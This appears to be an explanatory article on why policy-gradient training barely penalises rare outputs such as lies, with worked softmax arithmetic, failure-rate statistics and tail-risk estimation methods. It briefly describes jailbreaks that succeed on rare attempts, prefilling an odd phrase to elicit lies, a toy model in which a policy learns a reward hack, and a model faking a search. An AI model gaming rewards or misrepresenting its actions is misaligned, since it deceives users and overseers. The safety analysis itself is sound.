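# Why policy-gradient training puts little pressure on rarely sampled behavior

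## What does a policy-gradient penalty do to an output?

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning methods train a model by trial and error. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more probable and badly rewarded ones less so. Developers apply these methods to language models after a first stage of training on large amounts of text, both to improve answers in mathematics and programming and to suppress unwanted outputs, such as falsehoods or instructions for making a poison. But the algorithm penalises an output only when the model produces it during training, so it rarely penalises outputs that the model rarely produces.

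### How a language model assigns probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. For an item a with logit z(a), it gives

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over every item b, including a itself. Only the differences between logits matter: adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability where it was. And because an exponential is always positive, softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Training can make an output extremely improbable, but no finite change in the logits removes it.

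The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 make an output with probability 0.001. Any particular long reply is therefore very improbable, so it is usually more useful to consider the total probability of a class of replies, such as all the false answers to a question.

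In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt. The easiest policy to analyse is the tabular softmax policy, which has a separate, adjustable logit for every complete output. Every step of the arithmetic can be done by hand. A real network computes all its logits from shared parameters, so a change meant for one output also affects others. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the tabular setting is limiting, but theorists have obtained their cleanest results there.

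### An honest answer and a lie

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible replies, an honest answer and a lie, and the policy lies with probability p. The honest answer gets a reward of 1 and the lie gets 0, so the reward gap Δ is 1. The learning rate η, which scales each parameter update, is 0.1.

"Lie" here means any output that the reward's designers want to discourage. It doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone, or that it has intentions. The same arithmetic would apply to an insult or a faulty line of code. The value of p depends on which outputs the designers count as lies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures under three nested definitions. The first includes only harmful replies, the second adds replies that fail to refuse, and the third adds gibberish. Widening the definition can raise the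 measured failure rate but can't lower it.

Small values of p matter because, according to the same paper, the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the probability of failure. If one reply in a million contains a lie, a billion replies contain about 1,000 lies. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. With one reply per message, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about 2,500 times a day.

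Testing before release would probably miss a rarely sampled behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries. If each of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of seeing any failure is about 0.1%. Real queries are not equally risky, and the few most dangerous ones often account for much of the risk. But when Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to the same query, they found that many queries had a small, non-zero probability of producing the unwanted behavior, often below 0.01. Some were jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that had seemed not to work because the model refused on most attempts.

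### The training loop and the REINFORCE update

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a basic loop in which the policy generates replies to a set of prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the parameters a little in response. This repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches. A reward model is a separate network that predicts how much people would like a reply. For mathematics problems, a program that checks the final answer can replace it.

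A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current policy rather than from a fixed set of examples. In practice, the sampler can lag slightly behind the policy being trained. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an older checkpoint generates the rollouts and a ratio of new to old probabilities corrects for the difference.

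REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is among the simplest policy-gradient algorithms and still among the most widely used. For a rollout y with reward r, it makes the update

change in parameters = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y).

The last factor is the gradient of the log-probability of y, the direction in which a small parameter change raises that log-probability fastest. The number in brackets sets the size of the step and whether it follows the gradient or goes against it. A positive number makes y more probable. A "penalty" in this kind of training is just a step against the gradient, caused by a negative number, that makes y less probable.

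The number b is the baseline. A natural choice is the average reward that the policy currently earns on the prompt. The difference r − b is then the rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the policy's average. Nobody knows that average exactly for a language model, so trainers estimate it. Some train a second network, a "critic", to predict it. Others draw several rollouts for the same prompt and compare each one's reward with the average of the rest, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains. The popular algorithm GRPO also scores rollouts against others in their group.

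In a tabular softmax policy, a policy-gradient step on a sampled output y with advantage A changes the logit of y by η × A × (1 − π(y)), where η is the learning rate. The logit of every other output v moves in the opposite direction, by −η × A × π(v).

### One update by hand

Suppose p = 0.2. The policy is honest four times in five, so its average reward is 0.8. A lie has an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and an honest answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

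If the rollout is a lie, the lie's logit changes by 0.1 × (−0.8) × (1 − 0.2) = −0.064, and the honest answer's logit rises by 0.064. Applying softmax to the new logits gives p = 0.1803. If the rollout is an honest answer, its logit rises by 0.1 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.004 and the lie's falls by 0.004, which gives p = 0.1987.

| Rollout | Advantage | Change in the lie's logit | Change in the honest answer's logit | New value of p |
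|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | −0.8 | −0.064 | +0.064 | 0.1803 |
| Honest answer | +0.2 | −0.004 | +0.004 | 0.1987 |

The probability of lying falls in both cases, but sampling the lie moves the logits 16 times as far as sampling the honest answer. The advantage is four times as large for the lie because the policy is already honest most of the time. The gradient is also four times as large, because its factor 1 − π(y) is 0.8 for the lie and 0.2 for the honest answer.

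The example also shows how the baseline keeps individual steps small without changing their average. Adding 100 to both rewards gives honesty a reward of 101 and a lie a reward of 100. The gap is still 1, so the advantages and everything else in the table are unchanged. Without the baseline, the update would use the raw reward. A sampled lie would then raise its own logit by 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 = 8 and lower the honest answer's by 8, enough to push p almost to 1 in a single step. A sampled honest answer would raise its own logit by 2.02 and lower the lie's by 2.02. Averaged over the two cases at p = 0.2, the logits would still move apart by 0.032 per rollout in favor of honesty, exactly as they do with the baseline. But training applies individual steps, and each would be more than a hundred times larger than that average.

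### Direct and indirect suppression

The table's two rows correspond to a distinction that Zhao and colleagues draw. Suppression is direct when the policy produces the bad output and the update pushes that output down. It is indirect when the policy produces something else and the bad output loses probability only because the alternatives gain, the total being fixed at one. (In a network with shared parameters there is another indirect route, since a penalty on one output may generalise to similar ones.)

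If p is held at 0.2 for five rollouts, one of them a lie and four honest, the update from the lie widens the gap between the two logits by 0.128. The updates from the four honest answers together widen it by 4 × 0.008 = 0.032. Direct suppression therefore accounts for four fifths of the total widening of 0.16.

The baseline changes that split but not the total. With the original rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of zero, a sampled lie has a multiplier of zero and changes nothing, while each honest answer widens the gap by 0.04. Five rollouts again give 0.16, all of it indirect. With a baseline of 1, the best possible reward, honest answers change nothing and the single lie contributes the whole 0.16. So a developer cannot increase the average pressure against lying by raising the baseline, because the contribution from honest rollouts shrinks as much as the contribution from lies grows.

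Both routes can work, at least against common mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested them separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct answers, so wrong ones could lose probability only indirectly. Another learned only from wrong answers. Single-attempt accuracy on the test problems rose from 63.2% to 74.1% with correct answers alone and to 75.7% with wrong answers alone, close to the 76.6% that the standard algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) reached using both. But the original model was wrong on more than a third of attempts, so the early batches contained plenty of wrong answers. These results therefore don't show that either route works on errors that appear once in a million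 rollouts.

The two versions differed more in how they affected other answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once. The penalty-only version kept that figure, while the reward-only version fell to 91.2%. Rewarding a correct answer takes probability from every alternative, including other correct answers, whereas penalizing an answer moves its probability to the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues also point out that the penalty-only version stops updating on a problem once the model consistently avoids mistakes there, which they consider an advantage because it prevents overfitting.

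Under the update rule above, penalizing an output raises the logits of the other outputs in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues derive the same pattern, up to a common factor, for individual tokens. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and one of them is penalized, most of the probability it loses goes to the others in that group.

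This matters when there is more than one way to lie. Suppose the 0.2 is split between a common lie with probability 0.19 and a rare one with probability 0.01, both earning a reward of 0. If the policy samples the common lie, the update lowers that lie's probability from 0.19 to about 0.171 and raises the honest answer's from 0.8 to about 0.819. The rare lie's probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0096, even though its logit rises slightly, because the honest answer's logit rises far more. This happens only because the honest answer already had most of the probability. If the common lie had started at 0.9, with the honest answer and the rare lie at 0.05 each, the same penalty would have raised the probability of both the honest answer and the rare lie. In a tabular policy, only a rollout of the rare lie itself, with a reward below the baseline, is guaranteed to lower that lie's probability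 whatever the other probabilities are.

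## Why does the expected push against an output shrink with its probability?

Training seldom penalizes a rare lie, so the average push against it must be weak. For a tabular softmax policy, a few lines of algebra show how weak. They also show that when a prompt has more than two possible outputs, the common outputs can change the probability of a rare lie far more than its own penalty does, and can raise it as well as lower it.

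### The expected update to one logit

The expected update is the average change in the parameters over all the outputs that the policy might sample. For the logit of an output a, it follows from the rule for a single rollout. That rule changes the logit by η × A(a) × (1 − π(a)) when the policy samples a, and by −η × A(b) × π(a) when it samples some other output b. Weighting each change by the probability of the sampled output and adding them all up gives

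expected change in z(a) = η × π(a) × [A(a) − Σ π(b)A(b)],

where the sum runs over every output, including a. That sum is the policy's average advantage, which is zero by definition. This leaves

expected change in z(a) = η × π(a) × A(a).

Mei and colleagues give this formula as the one-step case of a more general lemma, and *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar short proof. If two outputs have the same advantage and one is 100 times rarer, its logit moves 100 times less on average. The formula applies to good and bad outputs alike, so the logit of a rare output with a high reward also rises slowly.

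In a language model, a lie may depend on an unlikely choice early in the reply. For such sequences of choices, the general lemma says that the expected update to a choice's logit is proportional to the probability of reaching the point where the choice arises, times the probability of making it there, times its advantage there. Suppose a policy opens its reply with an odd phrase once in 1,000 rollouts, and lies half the time after that phrase. Take the constant of proportionality to be 0.1 and the lie's advantage to be −0.5. If every rollout began with the phrase, the expected change in the lie's logit at that point would be 0.1 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.025. Because only one rollout in 1,000 gets there, it is −0.000025. A user who supplied the phrase as the start of the reply would get a lie half the time, even though only one in 2,000 of the policy's ordinary replies is a lie.

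The choice of training prompts has the same effect. Mei and colleagues describe a case with several separate decision problems, where training never starts from one of them. The gradient for that problem is zero, however badly the policy behaves on it.

### The two-output case

If the only possible outputs are an honest answer and a lie, the average reward is pΔ below the honest answer's reward. The lie's advantage is therefore −(1 − p)Δ, and the honest answer's is pΔ. By the formula, the lie's logit falls by ηΔp(1 − p) on average, and the honest answer's logit rises by the same amount.

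The difference between the two logits equals the log-odds of the lie, log(p / (1 − p)). Its expected change per rollout is −2ηΔp(1 − p). At p = 0.2, this is the −0.032 we found earlier by hand. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, with η setting the unit of time, the log-odds change at the rate −2Δp(1 − p).

A change in log-odds is not yet a change in probability. Under softmax, a small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two expressions gives

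rate of change of p = −2Δp²(1 − p)².

For small p, (1 − p)² is close to 1, so p falls at a rate of about 2Δp². A lie that is ten times rarer therefore loses probability about 100 times more slowly.

One factor of p comes from sampling, since the policy produces the lie and is penalized for it in only a fraction p of rollouts. The other comes from softmax, because shifting the log-odds by a fixed amount changes a small probability roughly in proportion to its size. Lowering the log-odds by 0.2 takes a probability of 0.5 down to 0.45, a loss of five percentage points. The same shift takes a probability of one in a million down to about 0.82 in a million, which is a larger proportional loss but a much smaller absolute one.

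The table shows how the updates change with p when Δ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Probability of lying, p | Expected fall in log-odds per rollout | Expected fall in p per rollout | Fall in log-odds when the policy samples a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.0051 | 0.128 |
| 0.02 | 0.0039 | 0.000077 | 0.192 |
| 0.001 | 0.00020 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1996 |
| 0.000001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.2000 |

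The expected falls in log-odds are exact. The falls in p rely on the small-step approximation, which is close enough here. At p = 0.2, the approximation gives 0.0051, while averaging over the two possible updates worked out earlier gives 0.0050.

Dividing the lie's loss of probability by its current probability removes one factor of p, so the fractional loss is proportional to p rather than p². A lie at one in a million therefore loses a given share of its probability about 1,000 times more slowly than a lie at one in a thousand. This proportional rate determines how long training takes to reach a target.

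The result also follows from how little reward the algorithm has left to gain. The gradient points in the direction that raises average reward fastest, and a policy that lies once in a million rollouts is within one millionth of the best possible average. Mei and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one output is strictly best, the length of the gradient is at most √2/Δ times the shortfall in average reward, where Δ is the gap in reward between the best output and the next best. A policy that earns almost the maximum reward therefore gets almost no gradient, even if its designers would very much like to remove the rare outputs that cause the remaining shortfall.

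### Rare penalties keep their size

The last column of the table shows how much the log-odds of lying fall when the policy samples a lie, which is 2ηΔ(1 − p)². This drop grows from 0.128 at p = 0.2 to almost 0.2 when lies are very rare. Each penalty therefore gets slightly stronger as lies become rarer, so the average push shrinks only because the policy lies less often.

Honest rollouts do little to make up for how rarely lies are sampled. Each one lowers the log-odds of lying by only 2ηΔp², which is 2 × 10⁻¹³ when p is one in a million. Over a million rollouts, the honest answers together lower the log-odds by about 0.0000002, while the single expected lie lowers them by 0.2. In general, sampled lies account for a fraction 1 − p of the expected change in log-odds, and honest answers account for the remaining p.

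Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives the size of a single update for any number of outputs. The length of the vector of logit changes is

η × |A| × √(1 − 2π(c) + C),

where c is the sampled output and C, the collision probability, is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are identical. For a given advantage, this is largest when the policy samples a very improbable output while nearly all the probability sits on another one. A rare lie from an otherwise honest policy fits that description. Its penalty is close to the largest that softmax allows.

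Experiments on a language model show the same pattern at the level of tokens. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles using GRPO and sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability. The size of the gradient from a token was roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. When they updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of all the tokens shifted in much the same way as in a full update, whereas they shifted quite differently when the update used only tokens above 0.75.

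Yang and colleagues conclude that improbable tokens dominate training, which is compatible with the idea that training barely affects improbable outputs. Each update in their experiments averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, many of them improbable, but any particular token with a probability of one in a million rarely appears.

An output can also be rare without containing any rare tokens. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each make an output with a probability of about one in a million. If there are two options at each position and every token receives an advantage of −1, sampling this output once lowers its log-probability by about 1, compared with about 0.2 for an equally rare output that depends on a single improbable choice. (Some algorithms divide the update by the number of tokens, so the first output no longer gets the larger penalty.) The size of the penalty per sample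 depends on how the output's improbability is spread over its tokens, but in both cases it doesn't shrink as the output becomes rarer.

One remedy that Yang and colleagues propose is to multiply each token's advantage by απ + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability and α is between 0 and 1, so that improbable tokens count for less. This improved performance on the puzzles. But with α = 0.5, it would also halve the penalty on a lie that begins with a very improbable token, on the few occasions when the policy produced one.

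Large training runs do include some of these rare penalties. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. If every rollout had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a lie, a run of that size would include about 100 lies, compared with 20 million at p = 0.2. In a tabular policy, a penalty on one prompt has no effect on any other, so if the 100 lies were spread over 100 prompts, each prompt would receive one penalty.

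A developer could try to compensate with a larger penalty. To give a one-in-a-million lie the same average push as a lie at p = 0.2, the reward gap would have to be 160,000 instead of 1. The policy would still go about a million rollouts between lies, and when it did lie, the lie's log-odds would drop by 32,000 in a single step. A larger penalty makes each update bigger but doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that the lie is rarely sampled.

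### What the other outputs do to a rare lie

With two outputs, the lie can lose probability only to the honest answer, and the honest answer always has the higher reward. With more outputs, as the earlier example of a common and a rare lie showed, a lie's probability also depends on what happens to the others. The log-probability of an output is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, the sum of exp(z(b)) over all outputs. Both parts change during training. Leaving out the learning rate, the log-probability of a changes at the rate

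π(a)A(a) − Σ π(b)²A(b).

The term π(a)A(a) is the expected update to the output's own logit. The sum over all outputs describes the change in the denominator and is the same for every output on the prompt, whatever its reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. Output A earns a reward of 1, output B earns 0.5, and a lie earns 0. The lie has a probability of one in a million, and A and B share the rest.

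| | A at 0.7, B at 0.3 | A at 0.3, B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Advantage of A | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Advantage of B | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| Advantage of the lie | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| Change in the lie's log-probability from its own penalty | −0.00000085 | −0.00000065 |
| Change in the lie's log-probability from the denominator | −0.042 | +0.042 |

When A is the more common output, the lie's log-probability falls at a rate of about 0.042. When B is more common, the log-probability rises at the same rate, even though the lie is the worst of the three outputs and training penalises it whenever it appears. In both cases, the lie's own penalty contributes less than one part in a million per unit of time.

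In both columns, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.105 and B's falls at the same rate. The effect on rare outputs reverses because the more common of the two accounts for more of the denominator. The denominator therefore grows when A is more common, which lowers the probability of every rare output, and shrinks when B is more common, which raises it. The lie's own logit barely changes.

In this example the rise is small and temporary. As long as the lie remains very rare, its probability stays, on average, proportional to the square root of A's probability times B's. If A starts at 0.3, the lie becomes about 9% more probable by the time A and B are equally probable. It returns to its original probability when A reaches 0.7, and falls to about 22% of that value when A reaches 0.99. The rise is larger when the better output starts out rarer. If A starts at 0.001, the lie becomes about 16 times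 as probable before it starts to fall.

If the one-in-a-million output were an excellent answer with a reward of 2 instead of a lie, its log-probability would also fall at 0.042 in the left-hand column, so the fall does not show that training penalises the lie for being bad. Comparing the log-probabilities of two rare outputs shows how well training distinguishes between them, because the effect of the denominator cancels and only their own terms remain. For a lie and a good answer that each have probability p, the log of the ratio of the lie's probability to the good answer's changes at a rate of only −Δp. Training can therefore make both much rarer without making the lie much rarer than the good answer.

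Mei and colleagues show that training can be much slower when the best output starts with a lower probability. In their example, three outputs earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst starts with a probability of 0.94. If the best output starts at 0.05 and the second best at 0.01, the policy comes close to the optimum within 100 updates. Swapping those two probabilities makes the policy first move toward the second-best output, and it then takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. They used the exact gradient, so sampling noise cannot explain the delay.

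A small π(a) delays the suppression of a penalised lie, but it can also delay the reinforcement of undesirable behavior that earns a high reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from an alignment research group, considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly or use a hack that always gets full reward. If the policy starts out equally likely to try either, it learns to hack. If the hack starts out sufficiently rare, the policy first learns to solve the tasks properly, then switches to the hack with enough further training. In simulations with small batches, some runs sample the hack early and learn it then.

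The same analysis extends from single outputs to classes of outputs. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) tracks such classes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, defining a trait as any property an output can have. If each output's trait stays fixed during training, the change in the trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which an update multiplies each output's probability. With two outputs and small steps, this gives the same equation for p as before. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a quantitative framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

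Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on a tabular policy with 512 prompts, 16 outputs for each, and a reward that depended on a hidden quality score. They gave some outputs a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality to varying degrees. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation reproduced how its frequency changed over time. If no output had the trait, its frequency could not change. Similarly, when a rare lie gains probability because B is losing it, the change comes from what happens to other outputs.

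Dividing a class into many different wordings weakens the push further in a tabular policy. Suppose there are N equally likely wordings of the lie, with total probability p, and M equally likely wordings of the honest answer. The log of the lie's total probability then falls at the rate

Δp(1 − p)² × (1/N + 1/M).

This is the same as the two-output result when there is one wording of each. With 1,000 wordings of each, the push is 1,000 times weaker because the policy has to learn about every wording separately. A network can avoid much of this slowdown when its shared parameters let it apply what it learns from one wording to others.

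## What happens to a lie that never appears in a training batch?

The expected update averages over every output the policy could sample, but a training run only applies updates from the outputs it does sample. For a rare lie, the difference is large. If p is one in a million, a batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 0.1% chance of containing a lie. In every other batch, all the rollouts are honest and the log-odds of lying barely change. Under GRPO they don't change at all, because equal rewards within a group make every advantage zero.

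### The chance of never sampling the lie

If each of N rollouts independently has a probability p of containing a lie, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. For small p this is approximately e^(−Np), so it depends only on Np, the expected number of lies. The table shows this probability for a run of one million rollouts, and the expected number of lies in a billion deployed replies at the same rate.

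| Probability of lying | Expected lies in training | Chance that training samples no lie | Expected lies in a billion replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 90% | 100 |

In the last row, training would most likely never penalize the lie, and users would still receive about 100 of them.

A longer training run is likely to sample rarer lies. In 100 million rollouts, roughly the size of the run that Reflection AI described, a one-in-10-million lie would appear about ten times. But a one-in-a-billion lie would have a 90% chance of never appearing, yet at 2.5 billion replies a day it would reach users two or three times daily.

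### Why identical runs can end with different lie rates

At p = one in a million, almost every rollout changes the log-odds by close to zero, and a rare one lowers them by 0.2. The standard deviation of the change from a single rollout is about 0.0002, a thousand times the expected fall.

Suppose many developers train the same policy for a million rollouts, with the same settings except the random seed. Every run starts at p = one in a million.

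| Lies sampled during the run | Share of runs | Final p, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.67 |
| 3 or more | 5% | 0.55 or less |

The average final value is about 0.85 millionths, though no single run ends at that value. The runs differ only modestly because, at a learning rate of η = 0.1, one penalty removes less than a fifth of the lie's probability. At η = 1, a single sampled lie would cut p to about 0.14 millionths, but p would still be unchanged in 37% of runs.

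Luck matters less as the number of sampled lies grows. The relative variation in that number is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of lies in a run. This is 100% when Np is 1 and 10% when Np is 100. The expected update therefore describes a single run well only if the run samples the lie many times.

Zhao and colleagues kept outputs very short so they could track the probability of rare ones exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete one prompt with at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every completion that contained a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. REINFORCE and PPO lowered this total quickly at first and then hardly at all. Another method, designed to sample bad outputs, pushed it much lower, yet all the methods earned nearly identical average rewards, so a developer who watched only the average reward would have missed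 the difference. The experiment can't separate the two explanations for the slowdown, because either a shrinking expected update or a shortage of sampled swear words could cause it.

### What a run with no lies rules out

A developer who sees no lies in a million rollouts can't conclude that p is zero, but can put a limit on how large it is likely to be. If an event never occurs in N independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p, and the 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

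If a million rollouts contain no lies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of lying is three in a million. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of million-rollout runs would contain no lies. A rate at the bound would still produce 3,000 lies in a billion replies. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion rollouts without a lie.

Ordinary safety tests are much smaller. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 10,000 replies would get a perfect score on that suite 81% of the time. Perfect scores are more informative about common failures. A model that failed on 1% of prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of answering 520 prompts without a failure.

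The rule assumes that p stays constant, but training changes the policy between the first rollout and the last. A bound computed from training rollouts therefore applies to an average over many versions of the policy. To bound p for the finished model, a developer has to sample from that model.

The test prompts must also come from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two, a perfect test score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment, because every failure could occur on prompts the test left out. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the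 tests resemble real attacks.

Finally, the samples must be independent. Reinforcement learning usually draws several rollouts for each prompt, and a prompt that produces one lie is likely to produce more. A standard correction, which Kaur recommends as a rough guide, divides the number of samples by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between rollouts for the same prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.1. A million rollouts at eight per prompt are then worth about 590,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from three to five in a million. At 1,000 per prompt they are worth only about 9,900, and the bound rises to three in 10,000.

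### Uneven lie rates

Two policies can have the same average lie rate but spread their lies differently across prompts. Suppose policy A lies once in 10,000 replies on every prompt, while policy B lies once in ten replies on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Both lie once in 10,000 replies on average, so a million rollouts of either policy on a representative mix of prompts would contain about 100 lies.

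Training would reduce B's lies far faster. On each prompt, p falls at a rate of about 2Δp², so the total push depends on the average of p² across prompts. That average is 10⁻⁸ for A and 10⁻⁵ for B, a thousand times larger. (Including the factor (1 − p)² reduces the ratio to 810.)

The two policies receive about the same number of penalties, but each penalty on B removes much more probability. Penalizing one sampled lie lowers p from 0.1 to about 0.086 on B's risky prompt, but only from 0.0001 to about 0.00008 on one of A's prompts. Suppose a developer trains on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 rollouts each, and one of the prompts is risky for B. The equations from the previous section predict that B's average rate will fall from 100 in a million to about 5 in a million. A's would fall only to about 98 in a million, because A would never lie on roughly 90% of the prompts during the run.

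Most real policies probably have a mixture of high and low rates of lying. Training then removes the concentrated lies first and leaves the thinly spread ones, so a rapid early fall in the average rate is a poor predictor of later progress.

Concentrated lies are easier to train away but also easier to miss altogether. If the developer picks the 1,000 training prompts at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them is one of B's risky prompts. The run would then produce a million honest rollouts, and a careless use of the rule of three would put the upper bound on B's average lying rate at three in a million, when the true rate is 33 times that.

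Lie rates in real models seem to vary widely between prompts, at least for harmful requests. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 such requests to five small models that had gone through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

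The wording of a request also mattered. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply about once in eight million attempts. For the worst of 25 rewordings, they estimated 28%.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different set of safety prompts. Sampling each prompt more times left the share of unsafe replies from Gemma 3n E4B at 0.63%, but raised the number of prompts known to produce an unsafe reply from 84 to 290. Some of the hidden failures were predictable from the text of the prompt. Of the prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B had not failed in five attempts, 16% produced a failure later, compared with 41% of the tenth of them that looked riskiest.

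Uneven failure rates across prompts also change how quickly repeated sampling uncovers failures. If a prompt has probability p of producing a failure on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested leading AI systems on 159 harmful prompts and found that the single-attempt failure rates mostly had a long tail of very small values. Averaging across prompts with such a tail turns the exponential decline into a much slower power law. Repeated sampling can therefore keep finding first failures on more prompts long after the riskiest ones have failed.

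### Estimating rates too low to observe

Researchers have tried several ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. The most direct is to make the test closely resemble deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI did this. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

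The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a behavior in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which better engineering could reduce. But their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehavior was about three in 100,000, so the method helps much more with realistic prompts than with very rare failures.

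Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so they could calculate how likely each query was to elicit a particular harmful answer even if the model never gave it. They took the ten highest probabilities, converted each to −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating these values to the logarithm of the number of queries. They extended the line to predict the highest probability in a larger set of queries.

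When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, their prediction was within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases. They tested the method on sets up to 1,000 times larger, always with queries from the same source. Calculating the probability of one specific answer also misses other wordings of it. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword, which catches more wordings but takes far more computation.

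Other work extrapolates over repeated attempts at the same queries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the results of a few attempts per query and uses it to predict the success rate over many attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes similar predictions from 10,000 samples in total and checks them against 10,000 samples per problem. If a query never fails in the small sample, its predicted risk depends heavily on the curve the researchers chose.

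Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which draws replies from a proposal distribution that produces the rare output more often. Each sampled lie is weighted by its probability under the original policy divided by its probability under the proposal. In the two-output example, suppose the policy lies once in a million replies and the proposal lies half the time. Each sampled lie gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002, and each honest answer counts as zero. Since half the samples are lies, the average is one in a million. A hundred samples would typically put the estimate within about 10% of the truth, whereas direct sampling would need about 100 million.

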